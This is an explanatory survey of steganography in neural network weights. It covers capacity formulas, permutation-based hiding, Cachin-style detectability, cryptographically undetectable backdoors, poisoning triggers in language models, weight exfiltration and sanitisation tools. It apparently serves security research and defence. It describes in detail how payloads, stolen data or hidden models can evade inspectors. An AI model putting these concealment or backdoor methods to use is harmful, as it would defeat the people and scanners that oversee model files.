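# Hiding and smuggling information in neural network weights

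## What it means to hide information in a model's weights

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. A training algorithm starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts each one until the outputs fit the training examples. After training, the weights determine how the model behaves. Developers save them to a file called a checkpoint, which other people can download and run. A small image classifier has a few million weights, while *Kimi K3*, a language model that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

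Hiding information in a model's weights means changing their values or order so that the checkpoint carries hidden data while the model still works. The altered model is called the carrier, and the hidden data is called the payload. Any digital file can be a payload, including patient records, a chip design, malware, or even another neural network. This is possible because computers usually store weights more precisely than the network needs. OpenMined's post *Neural Networks as Steganographic Vehicles* compares this to a photograph. Each colour value in an uncompressed image takes one byte, and changing the last bit of that byte makes no visible difference, so a sender can use that bit to store hidden data.

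### How a computer stores a weight

The traditional format is the 32-bit floating-point number, FP32. It is scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, 8 exponent bits give the power of two, and 23 fraction bits place the number between that power of two and the next. With *s* for the sign bit, *E* for the exponent bits read as a whole number and *f* for the fraction bits read as a fraction between 0 and 1, the value is

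(−1)^s × 2^(E−127) × (1 + f).

A weight of 0.25 has s = 0, E = 125 and f = 0. Flipping its last fraction bit changes it to 0.25000003, flipping the first fraction bit changes it to 0.375, and flipping the top exponent bit changes it to about 8.5 × 10^37, which would wreck the network. *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2023) makes the same comparison with a different starting number. Flipping the last bit changes that number by about 2 × 10^-7, and flipping an exponent bit changes it by 3.7 × 10^19.

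The bits at the far end are the low-order bits. Overwriting the last eight changes our 0.25 to at most 0.2500076, or by three parts in a hundred thousand. Networks tolerate much larger changes. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier measurements showing that several pretrained models tolerate overwriting 19 to 27 of the 32 bits in each weight.

Those figures are for FP32, and few large language models are still distributed in that format. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) surveyed Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. FP32 appeared in the most models, but many of those were small or used it for only some layers. BF16, a 16-bit format, took up most of the storage. It is FP32 with the last sixteen bits cut off, so it keeps all 8 exponent bits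 but only 7 fraction bits, and its smallest step is 65,536 times larger than FP32's.

Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. *QATFactory* (2026) describes the 4-bit format MXFP4, which groups weights into blocks of 32. Each weight has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, and each block shares one 8-bit scale factor. That makes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight, the figure in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion weights and takes up 60.8 GiB. In FP32 it would take up about 435 GiB.

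| Format | Bits per weight | Sign / exponent / fraction | 0.25 after flipping the last bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 0.25000003 |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 0.25024 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 0.25195 |
| MXFP4 | 4, plus a shared 8-bit scale per 32 weights | 1 / 2 / 1 | 0.375 (with a scale of 1/4) |

Many of the big open models of 2026 use the format in the bottom row or one close to it. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 for MXFP4 from fine-tuning (further training after the main training) onward. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek V4 Pro as a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit weights, and Mistral offers Mistral Small 4 as both an 8-bit and a 4-bit checkpoint. Developers still release full 16-bit models too. The 375-billion-weight model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) takes 706.3 GiB in BF16, and its developers also released a 4-bit version that scores 0.74 points lower on average across three benchmarks.

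That last number is a rough measure of the slack in a 16-bit checkpoint, since three quarters of the bits in most weights can be removed with little effect on the model. It is rough because a quantiser picks the best rounding it can find, whereas hiding a payload replaces bits with whatever the payload contains. If the model is distributed as a 4-bit file, most of that slack is gone. However, models now have far more weights. AlexNet, an image classifier common in the early experiments, has 61 million, and Kimi K3 has some 46,000 times as many. If a model of that size could spare a single bit in every hundred weights, it could still hold 3.5 GB of hidden data.

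### Steganography, encryption and watermarking

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking object. A sender puts the message into the object, and a receiver who knows the method, and often shares a key with the sender, extracts it. An inspector can examine the object to try to determine whether it contains a message, which is called steganalysis. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes steganography more formally, with an encoding algorithm that maps a secret message and an optional key to a "cover object" and a decoding algorithm that recovers the message. When the object is a model's weights, the inspector might be a security team checking outgoing files or a repository scanning uploads.

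Encryption hides the content of a message but not its existence, so anyone who finds an encrypted file can block it or demand the key. Steganography tries to keep an inspector from suspecting that there is a message, so it fails once the inspector knows about one, even if nobody can read it. The two work well together, and OpenMined expects any practical covert channel to use both. Encrypting a message before hiding it in weights also helps it blend in, because encrypted data looks like random noise and the low-order bits of trained weights look nearly random. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, attribute the appeal of neural networks as carriers to this lack of pattern and to their tolerance for errors.

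Watermarking is the closer relative. Chaganti, Ravi and colleagues (2021), in *Stegomalware*, a survey of malware hidden in images, treat it and steganography as the two branches of information hiding and separate them by purpose: a watermark protects and claims ownership. Its message is about the carrier ("this model is ours"), and the owner can announce it to the world without spoiling it, provided a thief cannot scrub it out. A smuggled payload usually has nothing to do with its carrier. The techniques overlap a good deal, though. A network's internal units can change places, if everything connected to them moves too, without changing what the network computes. This is permutation symmetry, and Wood and Stringer describe uses of it for watermarking models, for hiding payloads in them and for destroying payloads that someone else has hidden. (In research on language models "watermarking"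 more often means marking the text that a model writes, which is a separate subject.)

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

Releasing a model can leak private data hidden in its weights. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) describes a company with sensitive records that trains a model using someone else's code. The code runs in a sealed environment and cannot contact its author, but it writes some of the records into the model. The company tests the model, finds it accurate and publishes it, and the code's author then extracts the records from the published version. Someone with the weights (white-box access) can read the data directly. Song and colleagues could also extract it, one bit per query, when they could only send inputs and see outputs (black-box access). OpenMined raises an insider version, in which an employee uploads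 a neural network whose weights encode company secrets, and the upload looks like normal work.

*Malicious code arrives inside a downloaded model.* The attacker publishes a model with a payload hidden in its weights, and the victim downloads it. Loading the weights does not run the payload, so another program on the victim's machine has to extract and execute it. Wood and Stringer assume that the attacker has arranged for a small routine to do this when the model loads. An attacker who can arrange that can already run code on the victim's machine, but hiding the payload in the weights helps it get past scanners that look for known malware.

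The payload hidden in a model's weights can be another model's weights, so someone who reviews only the carrier would miss the hidden model. The obstacle is size. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model takes 12.8 GiB in its 4-bit form. One bit from each of K2-Horizon's 375 billion weights would provide about 44 GiB, enough for three copies if the carrier can give up those bits without harm. Hiding a model this way differs from adding a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that someone trains into a model and that a particular input triggers. A backdoor is part of what the model does, so there is no payload to read back.

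In weight exfiltration, someone steals the weights themselves, usually by copying the file without any steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* considers an attacker who does hide them, in the responses that the model's servers send to users, so the weights are the payload rather than the carrier. *StegoNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) puts realistic malware at around 100 KB, and K2-Horizon's BF16 checkpoint is more than seven million times that size. A cap on outgoing traffic can therefore slow down a weight thief, but it does nothing about a customer list hidden in a model that the company releases on purpose.

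### Four measures and what they cost each other

A carrier's capacity is the number of payload bits it can hold while still working acceptably. For plain overwriting, this is the number of weights times the number of bits overwritten in each, so ten million weights at eight bits each hold 10 MB.

What counts as "acceptably" depends on loss of accuracy, the drop in the model's score on a standard test. The limit is a judgement, and quantisation has made users more tolerant of loss. K2-Horizon's developers accepted a loss of 0.74 points in exchange for faster arithmetic, and a carrier that lost that much would not stand out among ordinary 4-bit releases.

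Recovery is the share of payload bits that come back correct. Guessing gets about half of a random bit string right, so 50% recovery means that no information survived. The recovery needed depends on the payload, since a face stays recognisable with 1% of the bits wrong but a single wrong bit can break a program. Recovery also depends on whether the model file is changed before the payload is extracted. Wood and Stringer assume that the user runs the model exactly as downloaded, with no fine-tuning or quantisation, which favours the attacker.

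Detectability is how well an inspector can tell models with hidden information from clean ones, counting both false alarms and misses. It depends on what the inspector can compare a model with. Comparing it with a reference checkpoint, a trusted copy of the same model, immediately reveals any change. But most models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned and so are supposed to differ from their originals. Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned models, over 99% of the total. In the families they examined, the weights had moved from the base model by small amounts centred on zero, so an inspector learns very little from finding small changes.

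These measures conflict. Each additional low-order bit that a sender uses roughly doubles the largest possible error in the weight, so storing more data reduces accuracy. It also makes the payload easier to detect. Gilkarov and Dubin could seldom detect payloads confined to the lowest bits but caught them almost perfectly once the payload reached the upper fraction bits. However, payloads in the lowest bits are the least likely to survive, because converting a checkpoint from FP32 to BF16 discards the last sixteen bits of each weight. Moving the payload to higher bits makes it more durable but reduces accuracy and concealment. A sender can instead stay in the low bits and store everything three times, so that the receiver can take a majority vote, but this cuts capacity to a third and does not help if the whole region is discarded. A sender could also add space. OpenMined points out that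 storing 32-bit weights as 64-bit numbers would add 32 bits to each, but this doubles the file size, which an inspector can see without opening the file.

Hiding information in the order of a network's units does not reduce the network's accuracy in exact arithmetic. But an ordering holds far less than one bit per weight, and an inspector can destroy the payload without finding it by shuffling the units at random.

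### A short history

This line of research began in 2017, when Song and colleagues showed how to steal training data by hiding it in a model's weights. In 2020, Liu and colleagues used weights to deliver malware instead. Their method, StegoNet, hid it in image classifiers, including 8-bit ones whose weights had too little spare capacity for simple overwriting to work. EvilModel (2021) also hid malware in weights, and MaleficNet (2022) used spread-spectrum coding, a radio technique, to spread each payload bit thinly over many weights. Research on detection started later, and Gilkarov and Dubin's 2023 paper was, as far as they knew, the first on finding payloads in the low-order bits of model weights. Most of these experiments used networks that are tiny by present standards. Research moved to large language models with *MEASER* (2025), on embedding malware in open-source ones, and with Wood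 and Stringer's work on permutations in September 2026. In the real attacks that Wood and Stringer know of, the malicious payload was typically in code and data outside the weights.

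## What mathematics shows about capacity, detection and erasure

The capacity of plain overwriting is the number of weights times x, the number of bits overwritten in each weight, in the notation of *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026). In FP32, x runs from 1 to 23. A billion FP32 weights make a 4 GB file, which can hold 125 MB of hidden data at x = 1, 1 GB at x = 8, and 2 GB, half the file, at x = 16. At x = 23 it can hold 2.875 GB, but the payload then replaces the whole fraction, leaving each weight only its sign and power of two.

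Saving the same model in BF16 halves the file to 2 GB. In the formula, x can now be at most 7, so the maximum capacity drops from 2.875 GB to 875 MB. Usable capacity falls much further, because the conversion discards the sixteen bits that affect each weight least. Overwriting the last bit of a BF16 weight can change its value by up to 1/128, or 0.78%. In FP32, a sender can overwrite the last sixteen bits without exceeding that change. For the same worst-case change to each weight, the FP32 file can therefore hold 2 GB of hidden data and the BF16 file 125 MB.

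These figures only count the places where bits can be stored. The formula has no term for accuracy, and any redundancy the sender adds leaves less room for the message.

### Capacity of an ordering

Reordering a network's units can encode a message without changing the value of any weight, so the capacity depends on the number of possible orders. If each row of a matrix holds the weights of one unit, and all n rows are different, the rows can be arranged in n × (n−1) × … × 1 = n! orders. A sender and receiver can agree in advance which order stands for which message. There are 2^b possible messages of b bits, and each needs its own order, so the longest message they can send is log2(n!) bits, rounded down.

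Four different rows can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Four bits need 16 orders and five bits need 32, so the order of four rows can carry 4 whole bits (log2 of 24 is 4.58), with eight orders unused. If two of the rows were identical, swapping them would make no visible change, leaving 12 distinguishable orders and 3 whole bits. Wood and Stringer consider duplicate rows in a trained model too unlikely to matter.

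For large n, log2(n!) is close to n × (log2 n − 1.44), so capacity grows slightly faster than the number of rows. Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, has 14,336 units in each feed-forward layer, and the order of the units in one layer can hold 177,267 bits, or 22 KB. That is about 12 bits per unit, but each unit has 12,288 weights, so the rate is roughly a thousandth of a bit per weight.

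The main internal channels (the 4,096 numbers that pass from layer to layer) must be in the same order throughout the network, so their order counts only once and adds just 5.4 KB. Each of Mistral 7B's 32 feed-forward layers can have its own order. Wood and Stringer calculated the total capacity of nine models. The table lists five of these totals beside the size of the model file, which is calculated at two bytes per weight for the first three models and taken from the released 4-bit files for the gpt-oss models.

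| Model | Capacity of the ordering | Approximate file size | File size ÷ capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) | 173 KB | 2.2 GB | 13,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 714 KB | 14 GB | 20,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.0 MB | 810 GB | 68,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.8 MB | 13.7 GB | 4,900 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.7 MB | 65 GB | 3,900 |

The gpt-oss models can hold more hidden data for their size because they are mixture-of-experts models, which split each layer into many small feed-forward networks ("experts") and use only a few at a time. The neurons in each expert can be ordered independently. The larger model has 36 layers of 128 experts, which gives 4,608 separate orderings, and it can hold more hidden data than Llama 3.1 405B with less than a third of the weights.

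Wood and Stringer confirmed the calculated capacity of Mistral 7B by filling it with an animated image and reading the image back perfectly. The capacities for Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-120b are only calculated, because those models were too large for their experiments. Even the smallest capacity in the table would fit a modest customer list or the 100 KB that StegoNet gives as a realistic size for malware. But the ordering holds too little to smuggle out a modern language model. The 16.7 MB available in gpt-oss-120b is about one eight-hundredth the size of gpt-oss-20b. One low-order bit from every weight of Mistral 7B would hold 875 MB, about 1,200 times as much as its ordering.

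### What "undetectable" means

A capacity figure leaves open whether an inspector would notice anything. The standard definition comes from Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, where the inspector's job is a hypothesis test: given one object, decide whether it came from the innocent source or from the sender. Write C(x) for the probability that the innocent source produces the object x, and S(x) for the probability that the sender does. The measure of security is the relative entropy between the two,

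D = Σ C(x) × log2( C(x) / S(x) ),

summed over all possible objects. If the two distributions are identical, every logarithm is zero and so is D. Nothing the inspector computes from the object can then help, however clever the test or fast the computer. If D is small but above zero, it limits how well any test can do. An inspector who never accuses an innocent object will miss at least a share 2^(−D) of the altered ones, so with D = 0.1 the inspector misses at least 93%.

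If four-row matrices without a payload come in all 24 row orders equally often, and the sender uses 16 of those orders equally often, then the other eight have C(x) = 1/24 and S(x) = 0, which makes D infinite. Wood and Stringer find the same result at full scale and call such a scheme perfectly insecure. Yet an inspector who sees only one matrix learns little. One of the eight unused orders rules out a payload, but one of the other 16 raises the odds of a payload by only half, and flagging all such matrices would wrongly include two thirds of those without a payload.

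An inspector can combine evidence from the many matrices in a real model. Encoding 177,267 bits in each feed-forward layer of Mistral 7B uses barely more than half of that layer's possible orders. A copy with no payload would have orders from the used half in all 32 layers about once in four billion times. An inspector who knows which orders stand for which messages can therefore detect a full-capacity payload almost with certainty, even if it is encrypted.

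Wood and Stringer propose that the sender and receiver use a secret key to decide which message each order stands for. They argue that, without the key, every order looks equally likely and the scheme is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense. This claim is a little too strong, because Cachin's definition puts no limit on the inspector's computing power, and a key of fixed length hides a pattern only from inspectors who cannot try every key. Nobody can try every 256-bit key in practice, so the difference is mostly theoretical.

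The assumption that innocent orders are uniform matters more. It is reasonable for a model trained from scratch, because training starts from random values and treats all the units in a layer alike, so every order is equally likely. But most models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned, and fine-tuning does not reorder units, so an innocent model has the same order as its base. If a model were presented as a fine-tune of a well-known base but had a different order, anyone who compared the two files would notice at once. Wood and Stringer exclude this case by assuming that the inspector has no reference checkpoint. They also suggest that a model might work very slightly better in its original order than in a shuffled one, because of rounding in the arithmetic, but they did not test whether an inspector could use this.

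### Nobody knows what innocent weights look like

Symmetry supplies a plausible C(x) for orderings, but nothing comparable exists for the values of the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that a trained model's weights are fixed numbers, and nobody can write down the distribution they came from. That distribution depends on the architecture, the training data, the optimiser, the learning rate and the random starting point, and a laboratory trains a large model only once, so it cannot estimate the distribution from repeated runs.

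Suppose, as a made-up example, that the last bit of a weight is 0 in 50.1% of cases in innocent models of some type, while an encrypted payload has equal numbers of zeros and ones. In a file of a billion weights, overwriting every last bit would lower the number of zeros from about 501 million to 500 million. That shift is more than 60 times the chance variation in the count, which is around 16,000. An inspector who knew the 50.1% figure would spot the shift, but to one who didn't, the bits would look random both before and after overwriting. In a file of only 10,000 weights, the shift would be 10 against a chance variation of 50, so knowing the figure would hardly help.

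Low-order bits that look random therefore protect a sender much less than they seem to, because tiny regularities become detectable across billions of weights and the sender cannot prove that there are none. The inspector doesn't know the distribution of clean weights either. The best possible test requires it, so a practical detector has to estimate it from a collection of models believed to be clean. A negative result is evidence only about that test and that collection, and cannot show that D is small.

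In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) draw a more confident conclusion from the same lack of knowledge. They alter one layer of trained image classifiers and observe that detecting the change means deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from, which they conjecture is intractable in practice. They may be right, but this is a weaker obstacle than having to break a cryptosystem. Nobody knows how to build such a test today, but someone with enough comparable models might.

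### A network hidden inside a network

Another approach is to assume that the inspector has the weights and could in principle search them exhaustively, and to show that the search would take too long. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, tried this for a payload that is itself a neural network. They trained one set of weights to work as an ordinary image classifier in the order the file stores them, and as a network for a different task after a secret shuffle. Wood and Stringer's reordering moves whole units and preserves the model's behaviour, whereas this shuffle moves individual weights within a layer and changes the behaviour completely.

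Guo and colleagues consider an inspector, such as a company's security team, who has the carrier's weights, understands the hiding method and knows which trade secret an employee might be trying to take. The inspector also has labelled examples of the secret task and lacks only the key that generates the shuffle. The inspector can then ask whether any shuffle of the weights brings the average error on these examples below a threshold L, a question Guo and colleagues call EXISTS-PERM.

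They prove that this question is NP-complete, both for networks that predict a number and for networks that sort inputs into classes. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check (given the key, the team runs the shuffled model), but a fast method for solving every instance would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

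The proof for number-predicting networks turns a logic puzzle into a small model. The puzzle's variables are true or false, and each clause names three variables, exactly one of which must be true. The model multiplies each input by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. Shuffling the weights changes which variables get +1, meaning true, and which get −1, meaning false. A clause on variables one, two and three becomes an example with inputs 1, 1, 1 and the target answer −1. If exactly one variable is true, the model outputs 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which matches the target. If none, two or three are true, it outputs −3, +1 or +3, which doesn't. A shuffle with no errors exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution with as many true variables as the model has +1 weights. Trying each possible number of +1 weights therefore shows whether the puzzle has a solution.

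This is a worst-case result. If the standard conjecture holds, it rules out a fast method that works for every network and every set of examples, including networks made of plus and minus ones with examples written to encode a puzzle. It does not show that the question is hard for an ordinarily trained image classifier. Many NP-complete problems are easy on most instances that arise in practice, which is why cryptographers require problems that are hard for randomly generated keys. Guo and colleagues' claim that their theorems make detection computationally infeasible is therefore stronger than what they proved.

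In practice, the key protects Guo and colleagues' hidden network. One layer of the classifier they used has around 10^152,336 possible shuffles, but an inspector who knows the method does not have to search them. The inspector can instead try keys, generating the shuffle from each one and checking the result on the secret task. Guo and colleagues mention that the key could be as short as a password that a person can remember, and an inspector could guess a weak password. An inspector could not feasibly guess a key of a few hundred random bits, even if EXISTS-PERM turned out to be easy to approximate.

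Their own experiment shows a different problem for the inspector, unrelated to computing time. They trained a classifier only on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and hid nothing in it. They then looked for the shuffle that brought its weights as close as possible to those of a separate network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten other classes. The shuffled model got 90.6% right on CIFAR-10, against 93.35% for a network trained on it directly and 92.84% for one carrying it as a hidden second task. With millions of weights to choose from, some shuffle will come close to almost any network of the same shape, so the existence of a good shuffle is poor evidence that somebody hid a network. The threshold L would have to fall within the two or three points that separate a planted network from a coincidental match.

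An inspector might also find a clue without solving EXISTS-PERM. Many image networks store running averages of their internal signals, and the hidden network needs its own set. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an extra set in the file would reveal the hidden network, and they repeated their tests with a type of network that doesn't store these averages.

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to get the kind of hardness that Guo's theorems lack. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a backdoor key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The bank does not have the key and cannot tell the model from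 one without a backdoor.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves, in two settings, that a company training a classifier for a bank can hide a backdoor in it. In the first, the bank can only send inputs and see outputs, and the method works for any classifier. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest, and overrides the classifier's answer if it is. Finding even one input on which the altered model and the original differ would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on them. However, a bank that opened the model file could see the signature checker.

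Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues manage it only for networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, where only the output layer is trained. An honest trainer draws the hidden weights from a bell curve, while the attacker uses a distribution that looks like a bell curve in every direction except a secret one, along which the values bunch at regular intervals. Adding the secret direction to an input flips the sign of every hidden unit, and therefore the decision. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that much of post-quantum cryptography relies on. Unlike Guo's proof, this one shows that anyone who could tell them apart in typical random cases could also solve the hardest cases of the lattice problems. A variant for another type of unit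 relies on the difficulty of finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random graph. Eggen and colleagues point out that in this variant the inspector's possible advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero, but more slowly than cryptographers normally require.

The guarantee is still weaker than Cachin's, because it applies only to inspectors with limited computing power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove that limit and allow many layers. Their backdoor is a secret vector that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output, so the model gives nearly the same output for two very different inputs. The probability distributions of the altered and honest models, including their weights, are close, and the gap between them is inversely proportional to the square root of the first layer's compression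 ratio. If that layer reduces 10,000 numbers to 100, the gap is about a tenth, leaving aside logarithmic factors, and an inspector with unlimited computing power would guess right about 55% of the time. They also describe a flaw in the lattice-based construction of 2022, which they credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out. An outsider without the key can find inputs that fool the model more effectively than the key does.

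Their proof requires a random, frozen first layer, later layers that don't stretch or squash distances too much, and whole-number inputs. The frozen layer matters most because it gives honest weights an exact, known distribution, the C(x) that ordinary trained models lack. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers for that layer and runs everything else honestly, so the final model is as hard to tell from an honest one as the tampered numbers are from truly random ones. Choudhary and colleagues tried to extend such proofs to pre-trained classifiers by adding random noise of a known size to the weights. As Eggen and colleagues object, the proof then compares the backdoored model with a noisy version of the original, which nobody would otherwise have published. No theorem of this kind covers a language model trained from end to end in the usual way.

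These backdoors do not store messages, so capacity and recovery do not apply to them. The owner has the key from the start and reads nothing out of the file. At most, a backdoor can give a single "yes", such as confirming who trained the model. Bogdanov and colleagues propose using theirs as proof of ownership, since only the trainer can produce the secret vector and anyone can check it with two queries. Their theorem and that of Goldwasser and colleagues establish that somebody can tamper with a weight file in a way that no inspector can reliably find, but they do not establish how many bits a sender could hide in the same way.

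Detection also depends on how the secret gets into the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only add mislabelled training examples, such as a trigger phrase paired with a harmful reply. If ordinary training can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights agreed with this. The result assumes that the defender has already collected examples that set off the trigger, which is often the difficult part. It also does not apply to an attacker who edits weights or random numbers directly, so it does not help an inspector find secrets hidden by overwriting low-order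 bits or reordering units.

### Erasure

Sanitisation does not require detecting a payload, and here the mathematics favours the defender. Foundjem and colleagues prove the basic result for their tool GrayShield, which overwrites low-order bits before a model is published. Suppose the defender chooses a set of bit positions, such as the last 19 bits of every weight in certain layers, and replaces every bit in the set with a value that does not depend on the original bits. If the payload was only in that set, and the receiver reads only that set, the receiver learns nothing about the payload.

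Suppose the payload is 1011 and a tool writes 0110 over it. The receiver reads 0110, and would have read the same if the payload had been 0000 or 1110. Because the reading is the same for every payload, the mutual information between payload and reading (the number of bits that one reveals about the other) is exactly zero.

Error correction cannot overcome complete replacement of the bits, because it needs some of the payload to survive. If a defender instead flipped each bit at random with a probability of 10%, each position could still carry about 0.53 bits of information, and a sender who added enough redundancy would get the payload through. In the GrayShield paper's tests, the defense left recovery at about chance level whether or not the sender had used repetition or other error-correcting codes.

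Writing zeros everywhere would erase the payload as well as a secret random pattern would, even if the sender knew about it in advance. The paper's supplementary material contains a second proof that relies on a secret seed, but the argument does not need one. The percentage of bits recovered can be misleading. If 60% of a payload's bits are zeros and the defender writes only zeros, 60% of the bits will be correct although no information has survived. A recovery of 0% would mean that every bit had flipped, so the receiver could recover the whole payload by flipping them back.

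The same reasoning applies to orderings. If a defender shuffles the units uniformly at random, every order is equally likely whichever one the sender chose, so the payload is erased. Wood and Stringer use a slightly different shuffle, in which every unit must move, because a unit that stays put could keep a small low-order-bit payload intact. This leaks a little about the original ordering, since the receiver knows that no unit is where it was. With four rows, 9 of the 24 shuffles move every row, and the leak is log2(24/9), or about 1.4 bits. The leak never gets much larger. For the 14,336 units in a Mistral 7B layer, it is about 1.44 of the 177,267 bits the ordering can hold.

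Both results apply only to the places that the defender chose to erase, and a sender can use others. A payload in the higher bits survives if the tool overwrites only the lower ones. By default GrayShield skips the embedding layers and the final classifier, so a payload in their low-order bits also survives. The overwriting theorem covers only bit positions, so it does not cover a payload hidden in the order of the units. Overwriting might still spoil such a payload if the receiver identifies units by their exact values, and Wood and Stringer expect quantisation to break theirs for that reason. Foundjem and colleagues also exclude data in the file's metadata, code that runs when the file loads, and a payload that someone inserts after the cleaning. They tested only FP32 models of 86 to 125 million weights, and the theorem does not show whether a 16-bit or 4-bit model remains usable after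 complete overwriting. In a 4-bit file, overwriting the single fraction bit of each weight would be a drastic change.

A payload that affects the model's behaviour is even harder to remove, because sanitisation is meant to preserve that behaviour. Fine-tuning can change behaviour, but it is not guaranteed to remove the payload. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that gives identical outputs and whose weights do not change under the usual training method, whatever the training goal. A user would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but the theorem means that no one can promise in general that further training will clean a model that came from someone else.

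## Experiments that overwrite weights and measure the loss of accuracy

Researchers can find out only by testing how many of a model's bits can be replaced without much loss of accuracy, and most run a version of the same test. They take a trained model, measure its accuracy on labelled examples, replace the last bit of every weight with arbitrary data and measure again. They repeat this with the last two bits, the last three and so on, and plot accuracy against the number of bits replaced. In *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023) used a PDF of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* as the data. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of bits they could replace in each weight before accuracy fell by 1%.

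In nearly all the curves, accuracy stays flat for a long stretch and then collapses over two or three bits. One of Agrawal's models, an LSTM (a network that reads sequences), stayed at about 78% accuracy with 24 bits overwritten, lost some 4 points at 25 and failed at 26. The collapse is sudden because the possible error doubles with each extra bit, from 0.8% of an FP32 weight at 16 bits to 6% at 19, 25% at 21 and nearly 100% at 23. Beyond 23 bits the payload reaches the exponent, and the weight can change by a factor of four at 24 bits and sixteen at 25.

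### How many bits a network can spare

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*, ran the test on three networks that sort malware into ten families, using 15,356 programs. The simplest, a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, stayed above 80% accuracy with 21 bits overwritten in each weight. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, stayed above 80% with up to 22 bits overwritten, and a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with up to 24.

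The paper's totals are eight times too large because it counts bits and labels them as bytes. It gives the transformer a capacity of 3.92 GB, but the model's 176 million weights occupy only 703 MB. The correct capacity is about 527 MB. The transformer is also an odd choice for measuring spare capacity, since it has more than 11,000 weights for every program in the dataset and scored 100% before its weights were altered.

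Agrawal and colleagues applied their 1% rule to the perceptron's curve and got 19 bits per weight instead of 21, because Zhang's cutoff of 80% had allowed a loss of about four points from the starting accuracy of 84%. They then tested nine more models on the same malware families. Capacity ranged from 19 to 27 bits per weight, and total capacity from 7 KB, for a logistic regression with 2,560 weights, to 44.7 MB, for the image network InceptionV3.

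The 27-bit result is for a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Overwriting 27 bits of a weight leaves only the sign and four exponent bits, which fix the weight's size to within a factor of about 65,000. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the result to a training algorithm that does not need precise weights, but it is hard to believe because that is a lot of imprecision for any classifier to tolerate.

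*Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* repeats the range of 19 to 27 bits as a finding about pretrained networks, but Agrawal and colleagues trained six of their ten models from scratch. The other four came pretrained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), and for these the range covers only the layers that Agrawal and colleagues retrained on malware. In the network VGG16, those layers hold 5,130 of the 14.7 million weights.

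The number of bits that could be overwritten sometimes differed between pretrained and retrained layers. InceptionV3 tolerated 25 overwritten bits per weight in its retrained layers and 14 in its pretrained layers. The pretrained layers still held most of the capacity, 38 MB against 6.6 MB, because they have ten times as many weights. InceptionV3 was the exception. VGG16 tolerated 20 overwritten bits per weight in its pretrained layers, and when Agrawal and colleagues overwrote its 13 convolutional layers one at a time, the accuracy curves barely differed. Zhang and colleagues could overwrite slightly more bits per weight in the output layer of their perceptron than in its hidden layers (25 against 21), but the output layer has only 100 weights and adds little to the total capacity.

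*Energy Considerations* provides the better evidence on pretrained networks. Mei and Stamp tested nine of them on ImageNet and could overwrite between 18 and 24 bits per weight within a 1% loss of accuracy. They wrote zeros instead of data, but the two should give nearly the same capacity. If one step is the gap between neighbouring values of the lowest bit left intact, zeroing the bits below it produces a root-mean-square error of 0.58 steps, compared with 0.41 for random data and 0.29 for rounding to the nearest value. Each error is about 1.4 times the next, a difference equivalent to half a bit per weight. However, zeroing also moves every weight towards zero, which random data does not.

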